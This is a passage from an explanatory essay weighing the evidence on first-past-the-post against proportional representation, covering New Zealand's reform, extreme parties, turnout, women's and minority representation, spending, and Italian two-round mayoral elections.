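Voters have also punished small parties for what they did in government, which Popper thought unlikely. New Zealand First fell from 13 to 4 per cent of the vote in 1999 and lost all its seats in 2020 after another term in a coalition. But voters have sometimes removed only part of a government. Peter Dunne, the leader of a small centre party, was a minister in the Labour-led government before the 2008 election and in the National-led government after it.

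The 2017 election is the hardest case for defenders of the reform. National won the most votes, with 44 per cent, but New Zealand First, which had 7 per cent, chose to govern with Labour. In effect, a small party's leaders decided who would be prime minister. However, Labour, New Zealand First and the Greens, who supported the coalition, had together won just over half the vote, so the new government had the support of far more voters than National's had in 1978 and 1981.

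Governments can no longer pass whatever they like. Most have lacked a majority of their own and relied on small parties that support them on budgets and confidence votes in return for concessions. In 2019 Labour gave up its plan for a capital gains tax because New Zealand First would not support it. Bargaining can also put a small party's ideas before parliament. ACT, a free-market party that won 9 per cent in 2023, secured a first vote on its bill to redefine the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the founding agreement between Māori and the British Crown. The other parties voted it down by 112 to 11 in 2025, after a long and bitter public debate.

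New Zealanders' opinion of the mixed-member system was poor at first and then recovered. In 1999, after the first coalition had failed, 81 per cent voted in a non-binding referendum to cut parliament from 120 members to 99. In 2011, 58 per cent voted to keep the system. By then they had lived under it for 15 years, so this vote is better evidence of their opinion of it than any poll taken before the change.

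New Zealand is a single case, but it shows that coalition governments need not collapse constantly or prevent voters from changing who leads. It also shows that electoral reform ended regular single-party majorities, since the change was so abrupt. It is much weaker evidence about public trust or the quality of laws, because the most disruptive economic reforms had already taken place by 1996 and a calmer period might have followed under either system. A country without New Zealand's stable parties and professional civil service might also have had a harder time.

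### First-past-the-post as a barrier to extreme parties

Another argument for first-past-the-post is that it keeps extreme parties out of parliament. What counts as extreme is a political judgement, but the system works the same way against any new party with thinly spread support. The far-right British National Party won 2 of Britain's 72 seats in the European Parliament in 2009, under a party-list system, with 6 per cent of the vote, but it never won a seat in the House of Commons.

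Reform UK, a right-wing populist party that rejects the label "far right", faced the same barrier in 2024. Bunting (2024) calculates in *UK general election tests limits of first-past-the-post system* that it received 823,444 votes for each of its five seats, nearly 35 times Labour's figure.

Proportional systems let such parties in earlier and may give them power. The political scientist Matthew Shugart argues in a paper for the Israel Democracy Institute that Israel's single national district, its divided party system and the strength of its parliamentary majority give small parties great leverage. After the 2022 election, Benjamin Netanyahu needed far-right parties for a majority and gave their leaders senior ministries, which is the kind of outcome Popper feared. Countries can reduce the risk by setting a higher electoral threshold. New America's *Can Proportional Representation Lead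 to Better Governance?* argues that careful design can avoid both too few parties and too many.

Parties that win few seats under first-past-the-post can still influence policy. The UK Independence Party won only one seat in 2015, with 13 per cent of the vote, but the threat it posed to Conservative seats had helped persuade David Cameron to promise a referendum on leaving the European Union. People with radical views can also work within a large party and, if they win control of its leadership, may eventually control the government.

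### How the barrier becomes a boost

First-past-the-post can deny a party seats while it is small and give it a majority once it leads a divided field. Suppose a party has 15 per cent of the vote, spread evenly across all districts, and trails another party in every one. It wins no seats. If its support rises to 30 per cent and four rivals have 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, also spread evenly, it wins every seat. A proportional system would give it about 15 per cent of the seats in the first case and 30 per cent in the second.

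Britain has moved closer to the second case. The University of Exeter's *Small changes in turnout could substantially alter election results in the future* (2025) reports that the average constituency had 3.4 effective parties in 2024, compared with 2.4 at earlier elections. The number of three-way marginal seats rose from 17 in 2019 to more than 100.

In the May 2025 English local elections, Reform UK won about 41 per cent of the seats contested, while projections put its national support at roughly 30 per cent. In September 2025, YouGov projected that the party would win 27 per cent of the vote and 311 of the 650 seats in a general election, just short of a majority. Its vote share was one point higher than in YouGov's previous model, and it had about 40 more seats. Under proportional representation, 27 per cent of the vote would give the party about 175 seats, and it would need partners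 with about 150 more to form a majority.

These were projections, not results, and Reform's opponents may unite. In October 2025 Plaid Cymru won a by-election for the Welsh parliament in Caerphilly with 47 per cent to Reform's 36, while Labour, which had held the seat, fell to 11. In February 2026 the Greens beat Reform in the Gorton and Denton by-election, with Labour third. Voters in a by-election can learn from weeks of publicity which candidate is best placed to win. At a general election, voters in hundreds of constituencies would have to work this out at the same time, and in 2024 many were wrong about their own constituency.

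Reform won 29 per cent of the vote in Wales's election of May 2026, which left it well short of a majority under proportional representation. Elsewhere, proportional representation has stopped leading parties from governing alone, though some have governed in coalition. Austria's far-right Freedom Party came first in 2024 with 29 per cent of the vote, and three other parties formed a coalition without it. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom came first in 2023 with 24 per cent and entered government, but it needed three partners, who refused to accept Wilders as prime minister. The party left the coalition after less than a year.

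Germany's 2025 election allows a rough comparison of the two systems, because Germans cast one vote for a district candidate and another for a party list. The far-right Alternative for Germany won 21 per cent of the list vote and 152 of the 630 seats. It came first in 46 of the 299 districts, or 15 per cent. The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies won 29 per cent of the list vote and came first in 190 districts, or 64 per cent. A parliament of district winners alone would have had a smaller share of far-right members and a large centre-right majority. Germans might have voted differently if only the districts had counted, but the comparison suggests that first-past-the-post still limits the far right's seats when a moderate party leads. If the Alternative for Germany had won 29 per cent and led across most of the country, the same rule could have given it the majority.

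## Effects on turnout, representation and public policy

Countries that elect their parliaments proportionally tend to have higher turnout, more women in parliament and larger welfare states than countries with first-past-the-post. The voting system may cause these differences, as reformers often claim when arguing for change, or the differences may come from whatever led the two groups of countries to adopt different systems. Much of the research tries to separate these explanations.

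### Why voting systems are hard to test

A voting system is endogenous if its supposed effects, or the causes of those effects, also influenced the choice of system. This is almost always a risk, because politicians choose the rules under which they compete. In Norway, the Liberals and Conservatives agreed to proportional representation in 1919 because they feared the growing Labour Party, which fits Rokkan's account. *Electoral Rules and Minority Representation in U.S. Cities* (Trebbi, Aghion and Alesina, 2008) found a similar pattern in local politics. White majorities, especially in the South, tended to prefer city-wide winner-take-all elections when the Black minority was small, and single-member districts, which confined Black votes to a few seats, when the minority was large enough to threaten their control of the city.

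Parties do not always act from the same motive. *The opposite of containment* (2025) argues that Rokkan's kind of explanation does not fit Argentina's 1912 reform. The country had no strong workers' party to contain, and the pressure for change came from competition within the ruling party. Researchers therefore can't assume that correcting for one standard motive solves the problem.

Many countries that use first-past-the-post are former British colonies, so they often share a language, a legal tradition and other institutions. This also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the voting method when comparing, for example, Jamaica with Sweden.

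Researchers have three main ways to deal with this. One is a cross-country regression, which compares many countries while adjusting for measured differences, such as income. It covers real national parliaments, but it can't adjust for differences that nobody has measured well, such as how much a society values compromise.

A before-and-after comparison follows the same country through a reform, so features of the country that stay constant cannot explain a change in the outcome. Better versions also follow places that did not reform. If turnout rises by 6 points where the system changed and by 4 points where it did not, the estimated effect is 2 points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the reform.

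The third approach, which Fujiwara used in Brazil, compares places just above and below a population at which the law changes the voting system. These studies identify causes most convincingly, but their evidence covers only places near one threshold, and other rules may change at the same point. The law also determines which two systems are compared, and these are seldom first-past-the-post and ordinary proportional representation.

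### The gap in turnout

There is a good theoretical reason to expect higher turnout under proportional representation. In a single-seat race between two parties, extra votes matter only if the race is close. *Proportionality and Turnout* (Eggers, 2013) gives the example of two parties competing for four seats under a common proportional formula. A seat can change hands when a party has about one-eighth, three-eighths, five-eighths or seven-eighths of the vote, so parties have a reason to get their supporters to the polls even where one side is far ahead.

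The same reasoning implies that first-past-the-post can raise turnout in close races. In several theoretical models, Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2013) found that turnout was higher under winner-take-all rules than under power sharing when the parties were evenly matched, but lower when one party was well ahead. Laboratory experiments supported most of these predictions.

Across 579 elections in 80 democracies between 1945 and 2014, turnout was about 5 percentage points higher under proportional representation, after adjusting for other factors. That figure is an average from more than a million regressions with different combinations of control variables. The relationship passed the looser of two standard robustness tests but failed the stricter one, so the result depends partly on the choice of controls.

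Reviews of the literature are divided in the same way. *Explaining voter turnout* (Cancela and Geys, 2016) included 51 studies of proportionality and turnout, most of which found a positive relationship. *What Affects Voter Turnout?* (Stockemer, 2017) reviewed more than 130 articles and found a strong consensus that compulsory voting raises turnout, but no such consensus about the effect of the electoral system.

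### Turnout within countries

Eggers tested the theory on French municipal elections, where the voting system depended on whether a municipality was above or below a threshold of 3,500 inhabitants. Below the threshold, voters could support as many candidates as there were council seats, and the candidates with the most votes won. A list with about 60 per cent support usually took every seat. Above the threshold, voters chose a party list. The leading list received half the seats as a bonus, and all the lists, including the leader, shared the rest in proportion to their votes. In a close race between two lists for 27 seats, the winner would get 14 as a bonus and 7 of the remaining 13, for a total of 21.

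Turnout was about 69 per cent just below the threshold and about 70 per cent just above it. The effect was close to zero in the most competitive third of municipalities and between 1.5 and 2 percentage points in the least competitive third. This pattern matches the theory, but the difference between the groups was only borderline significant. Turnout in presidential and regional elections, which used the same rules everywhere, did not rise at the threshold.

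At the 3,500-inhabitant threshold, lists also had to alternate men and women, councils grew from 23 members to 27, and mayors earned about 25 per cent more. Eggers found that turnout rose most where women were already likely to do well, so the gender rule should have mattered least. At other thresholds where mayors' pay rose, any increase in turnout was concentrated in close contests, the opposite of the pattern at 3,500. These checks make the voting system the most likely cause, but the effect is small.

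Norway's 1919 reform is a closer comparison because it replaced single-member districts with party lists in larger districts. The old system was not first-past-the-post, however, since districts held a second round if nobody won a majority. *The contraction effect* (Cox, Fiva and Smith, 2016) compared turnout in the same areas before and after the reform and found that differences between areas became smaller. Turnout fell slightly, from 69 to 67.7 per cent, in the areas where elections had been most competitive. It rose everywhere else, and rose most where elections had been least competitive.

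The Norwegian reform also narrowed the gap between men's turnout and that of women, who had voted in parliamentary elections only since 1909. The gap fell from 29 percentage points to 21 in the least competitive districts, but rose from 16 to 17 in the most competitive ones.

Several other studies use similar designs. The next table shows what each one compares, and only the second involves single-member districts.

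| Place | Less proportional system | More proportional system | Effect of the second system on turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| French towns near 3,500 inhabitants, 2001 and 2008 | Most-voted candidates fill the council | Party lists with a large bonus for the leader | Up about 1 point |
| Norwegian parliamentary districts, 1919 reform | Two rounds in single-member districts | Party lists | Up in uncompetitive districts, slightly down in the most competitive |
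| Norwegian municipalities, 1910–1922 | Most-voted candidates fill the council | Party lists | Up about 7 points |
| Argentine provinces, 1912–1930 | As many votes as seats | Votes for only two-thirds of the seats | Up about 4 points |
| Spanish villages near 250 inhabitants | Votes for up to four individual candidates | Closed party lists | Down 1 to 2 points |

The third row comes from Paulsen (2022). In Argentina, a province used the new rule only when at least three seats were up for election, so some provinces switched back and forth between elections. This makes it easier to separate the rule's effect from general changes over the period.

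Voters care about more than proportionality. *The Effect of Electoral Systems on Voter Turnout* (Sanz, 2017) found higher turnout in Spain where people could vote for individuals from any party. The voting system was the only rule that changed at 250 inhabitants, and the two systems were about equally proportional in practice, so the choice of candidates probably explains the difference. Similarly, after France lowered its threshold for party lists to 1,000 inhabitants in 2014, places where only one list stood had turnout 2 to 3 points lower under the new system, and their share of blank and spoiled ballots rose by up to 16 points.

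Proportional representation seems to raise turnout in places where one party would otherwise be certain to win, so a country with many safe seats could expect some increase from reform. But these results don't support promising an increase of 5 percentage points, and a reform that replaced local candidates with closed lists might lose part of the gain.

### Women in parliament

The usual argument that proportional representation helps women is about how parties choose candidates. A party that can nominate only one person in a district may pick a man because he already holds the seat or because local members think he is a safer choice. A party with a ten-person list can include both men and women without asking anyone to stand aside, and it may lose votes if the list looks unbalanced.

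Across countries, the association between proportional representation and women's share of seats was once large. The political scientist Pippa Norris found in 2004 that women held an average of 15.4 per cent of seats under proportional systems and 8.5 per cent under majoritarian ones. Roberts, Seawright and Cyr (2013), in *Do Electoral Laws Affect Women's Representation?*, concluded that the true effect is weaker than earlier studies had suggested and varies from case to case.

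*Can Electoral Laws Increase Women's Representation?* (Roberts and Seawright 2008), an earlier version of that work, compares elections before and after 35 changes of electoral rules in 24 democracies with elections in similar countries that made no change. The estimated effect on women's representation was close to zero. Women's representation was rising almost everywhere, and this trend was much larger than any effect of the rules. In New Zealand it rose after the reform of the 1990s, but not much faster than before. France used proportional representation for a single parliamentary election in 1986, with no effect on the number of women elected.

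This is weaker evidence against proportional representation than it first appears, because few of the 35 changes replaced first-past-the-post with a proportional system. Many only adjusted an existing proportional system, for example by changing the average number of seats per district by more than 20 per cent. Such a change might have little effect on how parties choose candidates.

Roberts and Seawright also compared the two chambers of parliament in countries that elect them by different rules, so that voters, culture and period were the same for both. The chamber predicted to have more women usually did, but in about half the cases the average difference was under 2 percentage points or was the opposite of what was predicted. In the nine cases with the sharpest contrast between the two systems, the difference was always in the predicted direction. It was more than 5 points in three of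 them, between 2 and 5 in another three, and under 2 in the rest. A large change in the rules therefore probably increases women's representation somewhat.

In a third test, they compared countries with similar income, age structure, history and form of government. Proportional representation seemed to help women in countries that already had it. In countries with majoritarian systems, the estimates suggested that switching to it would lower women's share by about 1 point, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. This second estimate is the most relevant to a country considering giving up first-past-the-post, and it gives no reason to expect a gain.

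How parties choose candidates can affect women's representation more than the voting system does. In Britain's 2024 election, held under first-past-the-post, women won 40 per cent of the seats, but they made up 46 per cent of Labour's members of parliament and only 24 per cent of the Conservatives'. Labour had for years required some constituencies to choose their candidates from all-women shortlists.

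Party lists make a quota easier to enforce. When France lowered the population threshold for list elections in 2014, the new lists had to alternate men and women, and the share of women on councils rose by 7 to 8 points. The share of women among mayors did not change, because a rule about balanced lists does not apply to an office held by one person. A law passed in 2025 extended these lists to every French municipality.

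### Ethnic minorities and geography

The number of seats an ethnic minority wins under first-past-the-post depends heavily on where its members live. Suppose there are ten districts of 100 voters each, with 200 minority voters in total, and everyone votes for a candidate from their own group. If the minority is spread evenly, it has 20 voters in each district and wins no seats. If 60 live in each of three districts and the other 20 are scattered, it wins three seats, compared with two under proportional representation.

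From the 1980s, American courts applying the Voting Rights Act required many states to draw single-member districts in which Black or Hispanic voters formed a majority. The number of Black members of the House of Representatives rose by about half at the 1992 election, the first after districts were redrawn. A party-list system would not have needed such districts, but among the options available in the United States, single-member districts often served geographically concentrated minorities better than winner-take-all elections across a whole city or county.

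Concentrating minority voters in some districts leaves fewer of them in others to influence the representatives there. *Do Majority-Minority Districts Maximize Substantive Black Representation in Congress?* (Cameron, Epstein and O'Halloran, 1996) examined how members of Congress voted and found that, outside the South, Black voters would have had most influence on legislation if they had been spread evenly across districts. In the South, the best arrangement included some districts that were about 47 per cent Black. Electing more Black representatives and increasing support for policies that Black voters favoured were therefore partly competing goals.

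First-past-the-post is worst for minorities that are both small and scattered. Proportional representation gives them a better chance of winning seats if they can pass the threshold or persuade a larger party to include them on its list. It can also work alongside separate districts for a minority. New Zealand kept its Māori districts when it adopted the mixed-member proportional system, and Māori also entered parliament from the party lists.

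### Government spending

In *The Economic Effects of Constitutions* (2003), the best-known work on voting systems and economic policy, the economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini argue that voting systems affect spending by changing how many votes a party needs to win. With two parties and equal single-member districts, a party can win a majority of seats with just over half the votes in just over half the districts, or slightly more than a quarter of all votes. This gives it an incentive to spend on projects that benefit marginal districts. Under proportional representation it needs about half of all votes, so broad programmes such as pensions and unemployment benefits are more attractive.

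Coalitions are another reason to expect higher spending, because each governing party wants money for its own supporters while taxpayers as a whole share the cost. When one party governs alone, voters can hold it responsible for total spending.

Persson and Tabellini tested these ideas on up to 85 democracies in the 1990s and a smaller group they followed from 1960. They estimated that majoritarian elections reduce central government spending by about 5 per cent of GDP and welfare spending by 2 to 3 per cent. In a 2007 paper with Gérard Roland, they found that electoral rules affected spending in parliamentary democracies mainly through the number of parties and the frequency of coalitions.

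These effects would be large if they were causal, but whether they count against first-past-the-post or in its favour depends on whether a person wants a larger welfare state or lower taxes.

First-past-the-post may affect corruption in two opposing ways. Voters may find it easier to punish a dishonest politician when they vote for individuals rather than party lists. But small districts protect established politicians, because a new party needs many votes in one place to win a seat. *Electoral Rules and Corruption* (Persson, Tabellini and Trebbi, 2003) found some support for both effects, though the effect of party lists was more reliable. Persson and Tabellini later estimated that switching from electing everyone on party lists to electing everyone individually by plurality could reduce perceived corruption by as much as 20 per cent.

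### Acemoglu's critique

Persson and Tabellini warned, in a passage quoted by Roberts and Seawright, that countries may have "self-selected" into electoral systems because of culture and history that also shape policy today. Their solutions included comparing countries that looked alike on measured characteristics and using instrumental variables, which are factors that help predict a country's voting system but should have no other connection with its spending.

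Their instruments included the period in which a country adopted its constitution, since electoral systems go in and out of fashion. They also used two signs of European influence, the country's distance from the equator and the share of its people who speak English or another major European language.

The economist Daron Acemoglu challenged this strategy in a review essay, *Constitutions, Politics, and Economics* (2005). Latitude and language are connected with colonial history, and so with property rights, schooling and much else that could affect spending. As instruments, they therefore can't isolate the effect of the voting system. The dates of constitutions are less open to this objection, but Acemoglu argued that they predict voting systems too weakly to support the estimates without the other instruments. Matching similar countries doesn't solve the problem either, because it corrects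 only for measured differences.

Acemoglu regarded the book as a major advance in describing how constitutions and policies go together, which seems the right reading. Blume and colleagues (2009) repeated the analysis with more countries and largely confirmed the results for electoral systems, though not those for presidential government. Their replication shows that the correlations for electoral systems did not depend on the original sample, but it doesn't resolve Acemoglu's objection, because adding countries can't remove a bias that affects them all.

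Italy allows a test of the theory within one country. Between 1994 and 2001, it elected three-quarters of its lower house by first-past-the-post and the rest from party lists. In *Electoral Rules and Politicians' Behavior* (2011), Gagliarducci, Nannicini and Naticchioni found that members elected in single-member districts proposed a larger share of bills aimed at their own area and missed fewer votes than those elected from lists. Politicians could stand in both parts of the election but had to take the district seat if they won it. The differences remained when the researchers compared people who had narrowly won a district with those who had narrowly lost one and entered parliament from a list.

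This is good evidence that first-past-the-post makes politicians give more attention to their districts, which can mean better service or more wasteful local projects. It can't show whether a whole country would spend less, because both groups sat in the same parliament and voted on the same budget.

### Lijphart's 36 democracies

Lijphart's *Patterns of Democracy*, which defended the proportional view of elections, also compared how 36 democracies performed. It scored them on a scale from majoritarian, with Britain as the model, to consensus, with Switzerland and Belgium as leading examples. In the 1999 edition, consensus democracies managed their economies and controlled violence about as well as majoritarian ones, or slightly better. They did clearly better on turnout, women's representation and economic equality. They also had more generous welfare states, gave more foreign aid and put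 fewer people in prison.

Lijphart found no sign of worse economic performance where parties had to share power. This counts against a common argument for first-past-the-post, that it produces more decisive and so more effective government. His results are less useful as evidence about voting systems, because his scale of power-sharing combines five features: how disproportional elections are, the number of parties, the frequency of single-party cabinets, the strength of the executive over parliament, and whether business and unions negotiate with the government in an organised way.

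The last of these, usually called corporatism, need not have anything to do with elections. Liam Anderson (2001) argued that corporatism and independent central banks accounted for the good economic results of consensus democracies, and that their other institutions, on their own, were if anything associated with worse results. If so, a country that adopted only proportional representation would have no reason to expect those benefits.

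Lijphart's statistical tests were also lenient. He adjusted mainly for population and economic development, which leaves out many differences between Scandinavia and the Caribbean. He treated a result as significant if it passed a one-sided test at the 10 per cent level, so about one in ten comparisons would significantly favour consensus democracy by chance even if it had no effect. The pattern on social policy is too consistent to be chance alone. But many of the consensus democracies are rich countries in northern Europe with strong unions and a long social democratic tradition, and 36 countries are too few to separate all these influences.

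### One round or two in Italian towns

The evidence so far mostly concerns legislatures, but Italian mayoral elections allow an unusually direct comparison of first-past-the-post and the two-round system for a single office. Since 1993, towns with fewer than 15,000 inhabitants have elected their mayors in one round, while larger towns have used two.

Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini (2016), in *Moderating Political Extremism*, expected two-round elections to weaken small extreme parties. Suppose 12 voters in 100 support the far left, 40 the centre-left, 38 the centre-right and 10 the far right. With one round, if the two right-wing parties unite behind one candidate, they beat a divided left with 48 votes, although 52 voters are on the left. The centre-left therefore needs the far left to stand aside, and the far left can demand concessions in return. With two rounds, the centre-left can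 stand alone and still reach the second round, where it wins if at least 9 of the 12 far-left voters turn out for it. Many will do so to keep the right out, so the far left has much less bargaining power from threatening to split the vote.

The study covered 2,027 mayoral terms in 661 towns with between 10,000 and 20,000 inhabitants. At the threshold, holding two rounds instead of one increased the number of candidates by about one, or 29 per cent. This fits the earlier evidence that first-past-the-post discourages similar candidates from standing.

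Bordignon and colleagues measured the influence of extreme parties on policy using the tax on business property, which left-wing mayors set about 4 per cent higher on average. If extreme parties pull both sides away from the centre, the tax should change more when power changes hands. The variance of the tax rate was lower under two rounds than under one, by about 61 per cent within a town over time and about 71 per cent between similar towns in the same year. Mayors lost office about equally often under both systems, so more frequent changes of power can't explain the result.

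Other checks support this explanation. In a small group of towns where the researchers could identify candidates' parties, the Communists were less likely to join the main centre-left alliance under two rounds. Turnout fell in the second round by much less than the number of votes cast for eliminated candidates, so many of those voters accepted a second choice. Unlike Fujiwara in Brazil, the researchers found no sign of widespread strategic voting under one round. The parties seem to have coordinated before the election instead.

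Two other rules also change at the threshold. In larger towns, several lists can support the same candidate for mayor, and people can vote for one candidate and for a list that opposes that candidate. Bordignon and colleagues found no effect of the voting system on how many lists supported the winner, which suggests that these differences matter little.

The result also depends on moderate parties being larger than extreme ones, as they were in Italy at the time. If the extremes were larger, two rounds could strengthen them. The first round may also help extreme parties survive in the long run by making them more visible, according to a passage from the study quoted in Mapping Ignorance's *Single round versus runoff elections* (2016). Despite these limits, this is the best evidence that first-past-the-post changes policy as well as who wins, and here it does worse than two-round voting.

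### Satisfaction with democracy

People who voted for a governing party are usually more satisfied with how democracy works than people who did not. Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory (1997) compared 11 European countries and found that this gap was smaller in consensus democracies, where the losing side was more satisfied than in majoritarian systems and the winning side was less satisfied. Lijphart used related survey data to estimate that overall satisfaction was about 17 percentage points higher in consensus democracies.

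Part of such a difference may be arithmetic. Suppose a party governs alone with 40 per cent of the vote, and 75 per cent of its voters and 45 per cent of everyone else are satisfied. Overall satisfaction is then 57 per cent. If a coalition with 55 per cent of the vote governed instead, and the satisfaction rates of the two groups stayed the same, overall satisfaction would rise to 61.5 per cent because more people had voted for a governing party. Such a gain is real, but it can occur without voters thinking the system is fairer.

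Surveys from New Zealand give some support to a causal effect. Banducci, Donovan and Karp (1999) found that after the first mixed-member election, people were more likely to feel that their votes mattered, especially if they supported small parties. This happened even though many soon came to dislike the first coalition.

The wider comparison is less clear because satisfaction depends heavily on a country's circumstances. In Pew Research Center's surveys in the mid-2020s, roughly three-quarters of adults were satisfied with democracy in both Sweden, which has proportional representation, and India, which has first-past-the-post. In Greece, about a fifth were. The survey question also partly measures approval of the current government, so a scandal or a recession can change the answers more than any voting system does.

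### The evidence by outcome

The first eight rows compare first-past-the-post or similar majoritarian systems with proportional representation. The last two compare it with the two-round system.

| Outcome | Direction | Size of the estimates | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | Usually higher under proportional representation | About 5 points across countries; from 2 points lower to 7 higher within them | Moderate for uncompetitive areas, weak for a national gain |
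| Women in parliament | Higher under proportional representation | About 7 points in older comparisons; near zero across 35 rule changes | Weak for most reforms, moderate for a small gain from large ones |
| Ethnic minorities in parliament | Depends on where they live | From no seats to more than a proportional share under first-past-the-post | Strong for the mechanism, weak for the average effect |
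| Government spending | Lower under majoritarian systems | About 5 per cent of GDP, including 2 to 3 per cent on welfare | Moderate as a correlation, weak as an effect |
| Corruption | Lower where voters elect individuals by plurality | Up to 20 per cent in perceived corruption | Weak |
| Politicians' attention to their districts | Greater under first-past-the-post | More local bills and fewer missed votes | Fairly strong, from one country |
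| Economic performance | No clear difference | Small and inconsistent | Weak |
| Satisfaction with democracy | Higher under proportional representation, mainly among losers | About 17 points between Lijphart's two types | Weak for the average, moderate for losers |
| Candidates for mayor | More with two rounds | About one more, or 29 per cent | Strong for Italian towns |
| Stability of local tax policy | Greater with two rounds | Variance 61 to 71 per cent lower | Strong for Italian towns, uncertain elsewhere |
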